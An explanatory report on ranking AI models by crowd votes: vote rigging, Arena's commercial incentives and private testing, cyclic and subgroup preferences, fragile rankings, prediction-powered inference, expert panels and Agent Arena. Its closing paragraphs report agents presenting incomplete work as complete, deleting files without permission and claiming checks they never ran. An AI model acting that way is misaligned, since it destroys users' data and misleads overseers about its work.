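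Voters can also try to raise or lower a model's rank regardless of how good its answers are. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that about a thousand dishonest votes could change the ranking if a site had no bot protection or other defences. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) used about 1.7 million past votes and found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank. Both results come from simulations, so they show that manipulation is possible but not that anyone has done it on the real site.

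These numbers are small compared with the 9.2 million votes on the text leaderboard, but a new model may have only a few thousand. The first of the two studies was partly a collaboration with the arena's developers, who added defences to the site. The study found that these would make an attack substantially more expensive. The site has used bot detection and limits on votes from one network address, and in early 2025 its developers were adding logins. The site's filter for conversations in which visitors ask a model who made it catches less than 4 per cent of votes. Since September 2025 the site has also removed votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

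These measures mainly catch bots and people with unusual voting patterns. A person who occasionally votes for a model because they like the company would be hard to distinguish from someone who likes the model's answers. Such votes matter less, because each one takes a person's time and the votes of rival companies' supporters may cancel out.

### Who pays Arena

Arena's customers include the companies it ranks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, more than three times the December figure. This income depends on how many evaluations customers order rather than on fixed subscriptions, so Arena needs them to keep ordering.

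LMArena raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, when it was valued at $1.7 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A $200 million round in October 2026 brought the total to $450 million. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures co-led that round, according to Preqin's *Arena*.

Singh and colleagues accused Arena of policies that favour a handful of companies, but they didn't show that anyone had paid for better treatment. The private tests they counted took place in early 2025, several months before Arena launched its first commercial product, so revenue from that product can't explain them. That revenue could make the same policies harder to change now, and Arena may also come to favour its largest customers.

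LMArena denied giving anyone preferential treatment and said it stood by the platform's integrity. It also defends private testing by arguing that AI companies already try out many variants privately and that its site lets the public take part. Arena also has a commercial incentive to keep its ranking credible. Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, a note from an investment research firm, points out that competitors such as Surge AI use public benchmarks to help sell other services, while Arena's leaderboard is the product that customers have to trust. If people stopped believing the ranking, Arena's paid evaluations would lose much of their value.

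That gives Arena a strong reason not to change votes or scores for a customer. It is a weaker safeguard against rules that favor customers and that few leaderboard readers know about. For example, a developer benefits if it can test 27 variants and keep 26 results private, and Arena can allow this while counting every vote honestly.

### Which reforms are in force

Singh and colleagues asked for five changes. The table compares them with Arena's current policy.

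| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Not adopted. Results for unreleased models go only to the developer, who may also withdraw a model during the test. |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | Not adopted. The only limit is the capacity of Arena's system. |
| Retire open and company-owned models at equal rates | Not adopted. Arena may retire a model if, for example, a newer one in the series exists. |
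| Choose battles that most reduce uncertainty in the scores | Partly met. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, and weighting offsets differences. |
| List every retired model | Adopted in June 2025. |

Arena has also acted on the problem of lucky scores. Since September 2025, it has labelled models that were tested anonymously as "preliminary" until they receive enough votes after release. LMArena had originally proposed this label only for developers that tested more than 10 variants in parallel, so the adopted rule is broader. However, the proposal required 2,000 new votes, while the current policy doesn't specify a number. The label also leaves the score itself uncorrected. Arena could instead exclude the test votes. This is clearly feasible, because in July 2026 it recalculated several of Claude Fable 5's scores using only votes from 1 July onwards.

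Arena appears less committed to publishing votes than it was in 2025. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to release all the vote data behind the public leaderboard from 1 July 2025, so that anyone could reproduce it. Under the current policy, Arena promises to release only portions of the data, though it still maintains that outsiders can use them to audit the ranking.

Private testing remains the main gap. At least 20 per cent of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80 per cent can include an unreleased one, and readers can't tell how many of those variants came from the top-ranked company. Willison asked for a note beside each leading model giving the number of variants its developer tested and the scores of those it didn't release. The number alone would let readers estimate how much of a launch-day score might be luck. The unpublished scores would also show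 whether the developer's variants were generally strong or voters happened to like one much more than the rest.

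## Whether one ranking can serve all users and tasks

Even if every vote were honest and no developer tested private variants, a single ranking would still assume that each model has one level of strength for all users and tasks, and that preferences are consistent, so voters who prefer A to B and B to C also prefer A to C. The Bradley-Terry model makes both assumptions because it gives each model one number, and numbers can always be put in order.

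### Preferences that go round in a circle

A group can be inconsistent even if none of its members is. Suppose three people rank three models.

| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | A | B | C |
| Novelist | B | C | A |
| Student | C | A | B |

The programmer and the student prefer A to B, the programmer and the novelist prefer B to C, and the novelist and the student prefer C to A. One model in each pair therefore wins two-thirds of the votes, but the Bradley-Terry model would give A, B and C the same score and predict an even split between any two.

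A ranking can also mislead when preferences don't form a circle. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* that a model can beat every rival head to head and still not come first. Suppose each pair among models A, B and C meets 100 times. A beats both B and C by 51 to 49, while B beats C by 90 to 10. A has 102 wins, B has 139 and C has 59. When all pairs meet equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks models by total wins, so B comes first although voters slightly prefer A to B.

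### How the mix of voters decides the winner

Suppose casual users prefer model A to model B by 60 to 40, and specialists prefer B to A by 80 to 20. If casual users cast 70 per cent of the votes and specialists cast the rest, A gets 48 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2) and B ranks first. If casual users cast 80 per cent, A gets 52 per cent and ranks first. The ranking changes with the mix of voters, even though the models and each group's preferences stay the same.

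On the arena scale, A goes from 14 points behind to 14 points ahead. Casual users put A 70 points ahead and specialists put it 240 points behind, so neither figure describes either group's preferences. Error margins don't show this disagreement, however many votes are collected.

An arena can't correct for the mix of people voting unless its operators know who they are. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, has this information about its participants. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes Prolific's HUMAINE leaderboard, for which 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Participants chose a topic, sent the same messages to two anonymous models for at least three turns, and then picked a winner. They earned £9 an hour and typically took 15 minutes.

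Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's model Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it came fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

Chance must explain some of this movement, since many of the lower-ranked models are too close to separate. But chance should affect the political and ethnic groups about as much, and ranks moved only about half as far there, so age probably does matter.

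Petrova and colleagues didn't fit a separate ranking for each group. In their statistical model, the strength of an AI model for a particular voter is

overall strength + (age adjustment + ethnicity adjustment + politics adjustment) / √3

The method pulls the adjustments towards zero, so a group's ranking moves far from the overall one only if its votes provide good evidence for the difference. Petrova and colleagues then weight the groups by their share of the census population, so the overall ranking doesn't depend on which groups took part most. But someone still has to choose the target population, and a census doesn't represent well the people who use a hospital's or a law firm's software.

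The ranking also depends on what people are judging. Grok 3 came second for reasoning and getting the task done, but eighth for communication style. When participants compared the models on trust, ethics and safety, 65 per cent of their verdicts were ties, compared with 10 per cent when they chose an overall winner. An ordinary chat about cooking or sport gives people little reason to prefer one model's ethics, so the overall ranking is weak evidence of how the models compare on ethics.

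### Different topics, different leaders

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, sorted the prompts from 135,634 arena votes into 53 topics and ranked the models within each. About 30 per cent of the prompts concerned software or AI. The ranking for home maintenance was nearly the same as the overall ranking, with a correlation above 0.93, but the correlation was 0.70 for web design and only 0.60 for processing and analysing data.

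None of the eight Claude models in the data was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. A company that wanted a model to clean up its spreadsheets could have missed all three if it looked only at the overall top 20. MiniMax-M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics, where it won 138 battles and lost 30. The overall ranking also counted battles from more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there", and visitors picked a winner in 79 per cent of those battles.

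In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that the global ranking hides several groups of votes that are each fairly consistent and differ mainly by language. They fitted 389 rankings to 89,193 arena votes with a clear winner, covering 52 models and 116 languages. Most of the rankings used only votes with the same language, task or both. Grok 4, for example, came third overall but last for the language family that includes Arabic and Hausa.

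Their main result is that five rankings together "cover" more than 96 per cent of votes, while the global ranking covers 21 per cent. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the actual winner at least a chosen probability of winning, such as 65 per cent, and a set of rankings covers a vote if any one of them does.

This test is very easy for a set of five lists to pass. If five lists put the models in random order, with wide gaps between neighbours, each has an even chance of placing a given vote's winner above its loser. All five would get it wrong only once in 32 times, so together they would cover about 97 per cent of votes, even if every voter had tossed a coin.

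Rankings fitted to small groups tend to have wide gaps between scores. Moondra and colleagues accepted groups of only 50 votes, which gives 52 models fewer than two battles each on average, and a model that wins its only battle can get an extreme score. At the 65 per cent threshold, one of their methods selected rankings for Thai prompts, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese mathematics prompts, Arabic programming prompts and Romanian prompts that need specialist knowledge. These seem unlikely to be the five main kinds of voter, because none is for English, the site's most common language.

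Two other figures from Moondra and colleagues are also weaker evidence than they seem. They report that nearly two-thirds of decisive votes are cancelled by an opposite vote on the same pair of models. But if everyone had the same 60 per cent chance of preferring model A, 80 votes in every 100 would cancel, even with no difference between groups. They also describe the top 50 models as statistically indistinguishable, but in their own table the first model is 268 points above the fiftieth, which on Arena's scale means it would win 82 per cent of battles between the two.

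Still, models probably differ by language, since developers train them on far more text in some languages than in others. A fairer test would use each language's ranking to predict new votes in that language and compare those predictions with the global ranking's.

### A shortlist instead of a ranking

Khalaf and colleagues propose replacing the ranking with a maximal lottery, a method from voting theory. It gives each model a probability, chosen so that a model drawn at random with those probabilities gets at least half the votes on average against any rival. The models with a probability above zero form a shortlist.

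In the circle of three voters, each model has a one-third chance of being drawn. If the rival is A, drawing A counts as a tie, drawing B wins one vote in three, and drawing C wins two in three. The average vote share is (1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3) / 3, or one half. The same holds against B and C.

If one model beats all the others, the lottery always chooses it, so it would choose A in the example where A beat both rivals by 51 to 49. Entering exact copies of a model doesn't change the other models' probabilities, which is useful on a site where developers enter many variants.

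Khalaf and colleagues applied the method to 37,109 arena votes on 23 models. The lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, so no other model had beaten it head to head in the pooled votes. Any cycles, in which one model beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first, must have been among the models below it.

Pooled votes can hide differences between groups, as with the casual users and specialists. Khalaf and colleagues therefore also propose a robust lottery, which makes the worst result in any group as good as possible. In that example, choosing A alone would give specialists a model that wins only 20 per cent of their votes against B, while choosing B alone would give casual users one that wins 40 per cent of theirs against A. A lottery that picks A a quarter of the time and B otherwise raises the worst result in either group to 42.5 per cent.

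Khalaf and colleagues grouped the real votes by prompt language: English (26,172 votes), Polish (4,842), Russian (3,530) and Chinese (2,565). The robust lottery's shortlist was Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes set aside for testing, the lottery improved the result for the worst-served language and slightly lowered it for the best-served. This is better evidence of real differences between languages than the coverage figures are, because the test used new votes.

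The individual disagreements are less convincing. English speakers preferred Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while the other three groups preferred Flash, but the comparison is based on 54 English votes, 17 Polish, 10 Russian and 5 Chinese. The 23 models form 253 pairs. If half of those pairs were evenly matched, all three other groups would disagree with English speakers on about 16 of them by chance alone.

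A shortlist suits an organisation that can offer its staff several models but doesn't know what each person needs. A specialist who has seen the separate results doesn't need the draw and should choose B.

### Two votes out of 57,477

The order at the top can also depend on very few votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. The table shows how many votes they had to remove.

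| Data | Judges | Results removed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Public | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Public | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Public | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | AI model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | Mostly graduate students | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

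Removing two votes from Chatbot Arena made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap places in the ranking. In both votes, one of these versions had lost to a much weaker model. One visitor had asked how to package Python code, and the other had asked for ideas for programming projects to put on a CV. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.1 the answers, and it predicted that a typical user would prefer GPT-4's in both cases.

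The two leading models were almost exactly level, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. If a model has won half of 5,000 battles, removing one loss raises its score by less than a tenth of a point. Removing a loss to a weak model raises it more, but the gap must still have been tiny. When Huang and colleagues left out all the second-placed model's battles, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader, and when they left out those of the second to fifth models, they had to remove 63.

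The researchers deliberately chose the most damaging votes to remove. When they instead removed 1 per cent of Chatbot Arena's votes at random, the leader stayed the same in 77 of 100 trials. In all the other data sets, the leader stayed the same every time.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench may be steadier because it used expert judges and carefully written questions, but the table doesn't settle this. MT-Bench has only six models, which were probably further apart than the leaders of a large arena, and its ranking was also fairly steady when an AI model was the judge. Basketball has no voters, yet its ranking was nearly as fragile as Chatbot Arena's. The closeness of the leaders seems to explain how fragile a ranking is better than the type of judge does.

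### What a single ranking can still show

Most of these problems do not change which of two models ranks higher when the gap between them is large. In direct battles between models A and B, A's overall share of the votes always lies between its lowest and highest shares among the groups of voters. If A wins 55 per cent of the votes among casual users and 90 per cent among specialists, it stays ahead of B in any mix of the two groups.

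In mid-2025, two groups of voters, recruited in different ways, both ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro first. It led Moondra and colleagues' global ranking of arena votes, and in HUMAINE, Petrova and colleagues gave it a 95.6 per cent probability of being the best of their 28 models. But the two groups disagreed sharply about Magistral Medium, which was near the top in HUMAINE and last of the 52 models in the arena data. HUMAINE's longer conversations, its participants or the model's settings could each explain the difference.

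Separate leaderboards for each language or subject address part of the criticism, but they need many more votes. If Khalaf and colleagues' 2,565 Chinese votes were spread evenly over 23 models, each model would have about 223 battles and a margin of error of roughly 46 points. With the English votes, the margin would be about 14 points. Combining a group's own votes with the overall ranking, as HUMAINE does, reduces this problem. Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets readers choose topics, weight them, and see how the ranking changes.

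A leaderboard for a single subject corrects the mix of tasks, but it doesn't make voters better at judging the answers. Jung and colleagues used two AI models to check the answers in 2,143 mathematics battles. When only one answer was correct, voters chose it 74 per cent of the time. MiniMax-M1 ranked first in the mathematics vote but fourth for accuracy.

An expert panel also averages the preferences of different people. Cardiologists and family doctors may want different things from a medical answer, so a single panel score depends on how many of each the organiser invites. Suppose seven members of a ten-person panel share the casual users' preferences from the earlier example, and three share the specialists'. Replacing one of the three with someone from the larger group raises that group's share from 70 to 80 per cent, which is enough to reverse the order. The organiser at least knows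 who the members are, and can publish the cardiologists' ranking separately.

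## How many expert judgements are needed, and how to combine them with votes

If an organiser can pay for only a few hundred expert judgements, whether they are worth adding to 10,000 free votes depends on how far the voters' shared error moves the result.

Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A's smoother style wins it 55 per cent of the votes. This shared error shifts the result by 5 percentage points. For evenly matched models, a win rate from n independent comparisons has a standard error of about 50/√n points. With 10,000 votes, the standard error is half a point, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 54 to 56 per cent, which excludes the correct value of 50 per cent.

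Experts without a shared error would be right on average, and at 100 comparisons their standard error is 5 points. With more than 100, their typical error is smaller than the voters', however many people vote. For a shift of b points, the threshold is

n = (50/b)²

| Shift in the vote | Lead it creates between equal models | Expert comparisons needed to beat any number of votes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 arena points | 25 |
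| 5 points | 35 | 100 |
| 2 points | 14 | 625 |
| 1 point | 7 | 2,500 |

It is therefore expensive to get a more accurate result from expert review than from votes with a small bias. A 1-point shift could change the order of several leading models on Arena's text leaderboard, but 2,500 expert comparisons of a single pair of models would cost about $215,000 at GDPval's $86 for a first review.

A smaller typical error doesn't always mean a better chance of putting two models in the right order. Suppose bias shifts the vote 5 percentage points against model A. If A's answers are better 52 per cent of the time, 10,000 votes will centre on 47 per cent and almost always put B first, while 100 expert comparisons will put A first about two times in three. If A's answers are better 58 per cent of the time, the votes will centre on 53 per cent and almost always get the order right, while the experts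 will do so about 95 per cent of the time. Experts help most when the gap between the models is smaller than the bias, but smaller gaps also take more comparisons to detect. Distinguishing 52 per cent from 50 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level takes about 2,400 comparisons.

These calculations assume that the experts are unbiased and that their comparisons are independent. If the experts' tastes shift their result by 3 points where voters are off by 5, the experts need about 156 comparisons instead of 100. If the experts are off by 5 or more, no number is enough. The comparisons are not independent if ten people make ten each, because each person's habits affect all ten of their comparisons. If the errors in one person's comparisons have a correlation of 0.1, the hundred comparisons are worth only about 53 independent ones.

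### Correcting the vote with a checked sample

In practice, nobody knows the size of the shift until experts have judged some of the same battles as the voters. Once they have, the organiser can use the difference to correct the whole vote. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this method for researchers who have a few careful measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning system. The method makes no assumptions about how the system works, so crowd votes can take the place of its predictions. Score each verdict 1 if it favours A and 0 if it favours B. The corrected estimate of A's win rate is

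average vote in all battles + average of (expert verdict − vote) in the checked battles

In this invented example, experts check 400 battles out of 10,000.

| | 400 checked battles | All 10,000 battles |
|---|---|---|
| Voters chose A | 54% | 53% |
| Experts chose A | 48% | unknown |

In the checked battles, voters chose A 6 points more often than the experts did, so the corrected estimate is 47 per cent (53 − 6). This is a point below the experts' own figure because A's share of the votes was slightly higher in the checked battles than in the full record, which suggests that the sample slightly overrepresented battles in which A did well.

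But voters also make random errors, and the full correction brings some of these into the estimate. *PPI++* (2023) therefore introduced a weight, w, that sets how much the votes count:

expert average + w × (average vote in all battles − average vote in the checked battles)

The organiser uses only the experts' verdicts when w = 0 and applies the full correction when w = 1. If voters and experts agree in 80 per cent of the checked battles, the best weight is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 47.4 per cent. The standard error falls from 2.5 points with the experts alone to about 2, which is still too large to show which model is better.

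Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, calculated how many expert judgements the method saves. When the votes are given the best weight and far outnumber the expert verdicts, the fraction saved is roughly the square of the correlation between votes and verdicts. If voters and experts each split about evenly between the models, that correlation is 2a − 1, where a is the rate at which they agree. At 80 per cent agreement the correlation is 0.6, so the organiser needs about 36 per cent (0.6²) fewer expert comparisons. The table applies these formulas to a study that would need 1,000 expert comparisons without the votes.

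| Agreement rate | Needed with the full correction | Needed with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 1,600 | 960 |
| 70% | 1,200 | 840 |
| 80% | 800 | 640 |
| 90% | 400 | 360 |

Below 75 per cent agreement, the full correction is worse than ignoring the votes. With the best weight, the votes do no harm, but the saving disappears as agreement falls towards 50 per cent. A better formula wouldn't help much, because Chen, Guo and Li explain that for verdicts with two options, the best weight already reaches the theoretical limit on how much the predictions can help. The saving also shrinks if the experts check a large share of the battles. At 80 per cent agreement, checking 2,000 out of 10,000 saves about 29 per cent instead of 36 per cent.

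A high agreement rate can be misleading when one model is much stronger than the other. In the Berkeley test of GPT-4 Turbo against Llama-2-13B, visitors and the first fact-checker agreed no more often than expected by chance, so using those votes would have saved almost no expert work.

Experts must check a random sample of battles. If they review only votes that look odd, the correction will be too large. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), poor predictions do not make the result invalid, but the predictions must be independent of the data used to check them. If an organiser trained a program on the experts' verdicts and then used the same verdicts to correct its predictions, the margins of error would be too narrow.

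Each model on a leaderboard needs its own correction, because voters' errors may help a flattering model more than a blunt one. If each of ten models needs 640 battles judged by experts, the experts must judge about 3,200 battles in total, since each battle covers two models. Without the votes, they would have to judge 5,000.

### Predicting votes instead of checking them

Chen, Guo and Li mention expert judgement of language models' answers as a possible use of the method, but their three examples are all biomedical. Arena also combines a cheap judge with a more expensive one, though for a different purpose. In July 2026 it introduced AutoEval, which gives a new model a provisional score before many people have voted on it.

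AutoEval takes prompts from real battles and has the new model answer them. A program trained on millions of past votes then scores the new answer and a rival's, and converts the difference into a probability that voters would prefer the new one. Arena combines these predicted votes with human votes on other models to calculate the new model's score in less than an hour. Arena tested the system on models released after April 2026, using a program trained only on earlier data, and found a rank correlation above 0.98 between AutoEval's scores and those from human votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the one with the higher human score over 90 per cent of the time.

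This is an impressive forecast of the vote, but it would repeat any error that voters consistently make. Prediction-powered inference uses human judgements to correct automated ones. In AutoEval, those human judgements are the votes, so its scores can be no more valid than the votes. The program does seem better suited to this job than a general chatbot. Arena found that it predicted votes 8 to 10 per cent more accurately than leading language models. In September, Arena also reported that language models acting as judges chose their own answers 70 per cent more often than people did.

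### How many raters make a ranking stable

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many people an organiser should recruit for a vote. In this study, 1,915 native speakers of ten Indian languages compared seven systems that read text aloud. After passing a listening test and receiving training, they made more than 120,000 comparisons, using 5,357 sentences that included numbers, formulas and the mixtures of English and local languages common in India.

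Anand and colleagues then recalculated the ranking with fewer raters and compared it with the full one. They needed 100 to 200 raters to reach a rank correlation of 0.95, or roughly 6,000 to 13,000 comparisons at the study's average of about 63 per rater. With 200 raters, they also needed about 1,000 different sentences to rank five or seven systems, and about 500 to rank three.

Ranking five systems took about 200 raters, while ranking seven took only about 100. This may be because of the choice of threshold. If two neighbours swap places in a list of seven, the rank correlation with the original list is 0.96, which passes. In a list of five, the same swap lowers it to 0.90, so only a perfect match passes. An organiser who wants the exact order should therefore plan for about 200 raters.

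The systems in the speech study were also further apart than today's leading chatbots. The first led the second by 72 points, while the first and tenth models on Arena's text leaderboard are 26 points apart, so ranking the chatbots would take many more votes. Even there, second and third place were too close to separate after all 120,000 comparisons.

These numbers measure only reliability, because Anand and colleagues compared smaller groups of raters with a larger group of the same kind. The raters' preferences depended mostly on expressive delivery and clear pronunciation, and less on whether the system had skipped or added words. Anand and colleagues think this is because most of the systems made few such errors. Native speakers' preferences roughly measure what matters for an audiobook, but a bank that wants a system to read out account numbers should count skipped and added words separately.

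### A contest with three rounds of judging

Another way to save expert time is to let an AI judge or a crowd narrow the field first. *Findings of the First Teaching Monster Challenge* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest, run by National Taiwan University in 2026, that used an AI judge in the first round, a crowd in the second and experts in the third. Each competing system received a topic and a description of a learner, such as an eighth-grader with no background in statistics, and had to produce a complete teaching video without human help.

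| Judges | What they judged | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| An AI judge running on Gemini 3 Flash | 1,612 videos from 77 teams | Which 10 teams advanced |
| 59 paid crowd workers | 246 comparisons between those 10 teams | Which 3 teams advanced |
| 10 teachers, school principals and professors | 48 new videos from the 3 finalists | The final order |

Three experts watched each of the 48 final videos, for a total of 144 viewings. Watching the same 16 lessons from all 77 teams would have taken them 3,696 viewings.

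The AI judge identified the many weak or off-topic entries, but it did not help rank the best ones. Among the ten teams that advanced, its ranking had a correlation of −0.17 with the crowd's. The judge's top two teams came eighth and tenth with the crowd. Its average scores for all ten were within about 0.2 points of one another on a five-point scale.

This makes the cut after tenth place look rather arbitrary. The AI judge had ranked OmegaZeroRe ninth, and it finished second in the contest. Some teams just below the cut might have done as well, but neither the crowd nor the experts judged their videos. An organiser could reduce the risk of excluding strong teams by advancing more teams, or by adding a few randomly chosen ones from below the cut to see how they do.

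The AI judge would also have eliminated a program whose choices the crowd liked. The organisers had included this program as a reference, and it searched for a suitable existing video instead of making one. The AI judge gave its choices only 2.12 out of 5 for accuracy, mostly because they left out part of the requested topic. Yet the crowd preferred them to the fifth-placed team's videos in eight of nine comparisons, and to the second-placed team's in six of nine. The second result could easily be due to chance, but the first is less likely to be.

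The crowd worked more carefully than most arena visitors, since its members had to watch both videos to the end and explain each choice in writing. But 246 comparisons give each team only about 49, so the scores were imprecise. The two teams competing for third place, OmegaZeroRe and babyshark, had overlapping margins of error and a direct record of 4–4. The organisers' next tie-breaker was the overall score, which put OmegaZeroRe ahead by 1567 to 1505. OmegaZeroRe also had the better record against a common opponent. The tie-break rules were sensible and fixed in advance, but they couldn't make up for the shortage of votes.

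The crowd and the experts both put a team called tsunumon first. The experts reversed the crowd's second and third places, but the crowd had scored those two teams almost equally, at 1570 and 1567. The experts did not agree closely with one another. Their Kendall's W, which is 1 for identical rankings, was 0.41. Random rankings would average 0.1 with ten people and 0.33 with three, so 0.41 is stronger evidence of agreement if it compares the whole panel than if it compares the three experts in each subject.

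The crowd's written reasons suggest why the organisers still needed experts. A third of the reasons mentioned visuals, and many mentioned coverage, examples or whether the lesson suited the learner, but factual correctness was not among the ten most common reasons. The AI judge had flagged a critical factual error in 17 per cent of all submitted videos. The ten best teams may have made fewer such errors, but non-specialists could easily miss one in a physics lesson.

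### Arena's measures beyond the general vote

Arena has added several measures to the general vote, including an expert leaderboard, launched in November 2025, that counts only the hardest prompts from expert users. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* compares the general and expert rankings for 139 models. Grok 4.1 led Claude Opus 4.5 by 1465 to 1460 on general prompts, but Opus led by 1545 to 1440 on expert ones. Opus should therefore beat Grok in about 49 per cent of general battles and 65 per cent of expert battles. Models that reason at length before answering gained a median of 15 points on the expert leaderboard, while the others lost 9.

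LMArena attributes the wider gaps to experts' higher standards. But as with the clinicians' arena, both the questions and the voters differ, so Opus may just be better at difficult tasks. In July 2026 Arena also launched a leaderboard based on both the factual accuracy of answers and visitors' preferences, which addresses one of the main objections to the general vote.

Agent Arena, launched in June 2026, replaces votes between two answers with records of people using AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line. People give an agent a whole job, such as building a website or analysing a set of files. In one week, Arena recorded 160,480 such tasks. The first version of the leaderboard averaged five measures:

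- whether the user marked the task as a success
- whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints
- whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out
- how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command
- whether the agent tried to use a tool that didn't exist

Arena assigns models to sessions at random, so differences in the results shouldn't come from one model getting easier jobs or more patient users. It compares each model's average result with the average for a model picked at random. For example, if users marked 62 per cent of a model's tasks as successes and the average across models was 58 per cent, it would gain 4 points on that measure.

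Users of Agent Arena often know more about the result than someone who has just read two answers, because they wanted the job done and may have run the program or opened the spreadsheet before marking it as a success. But the first three measures depend on what users notice. Arena found that agents sometimes present incomplete work as complete, and a user who doesn't spot this may well approve it. The last two measures don't depend on the user's opinion, but an agent can run every command without an error and still calculate the wrong total. In November 2026, Arena updated its measures and definitions and introduced an overall Agent Arena Index.

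The Arena Alignment Index, published in October 2026, measures how closely agents follow people's intentions. It compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 scored among the highest, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. But Arena reports that even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't. A person who sees only the finished work could easily miss both.
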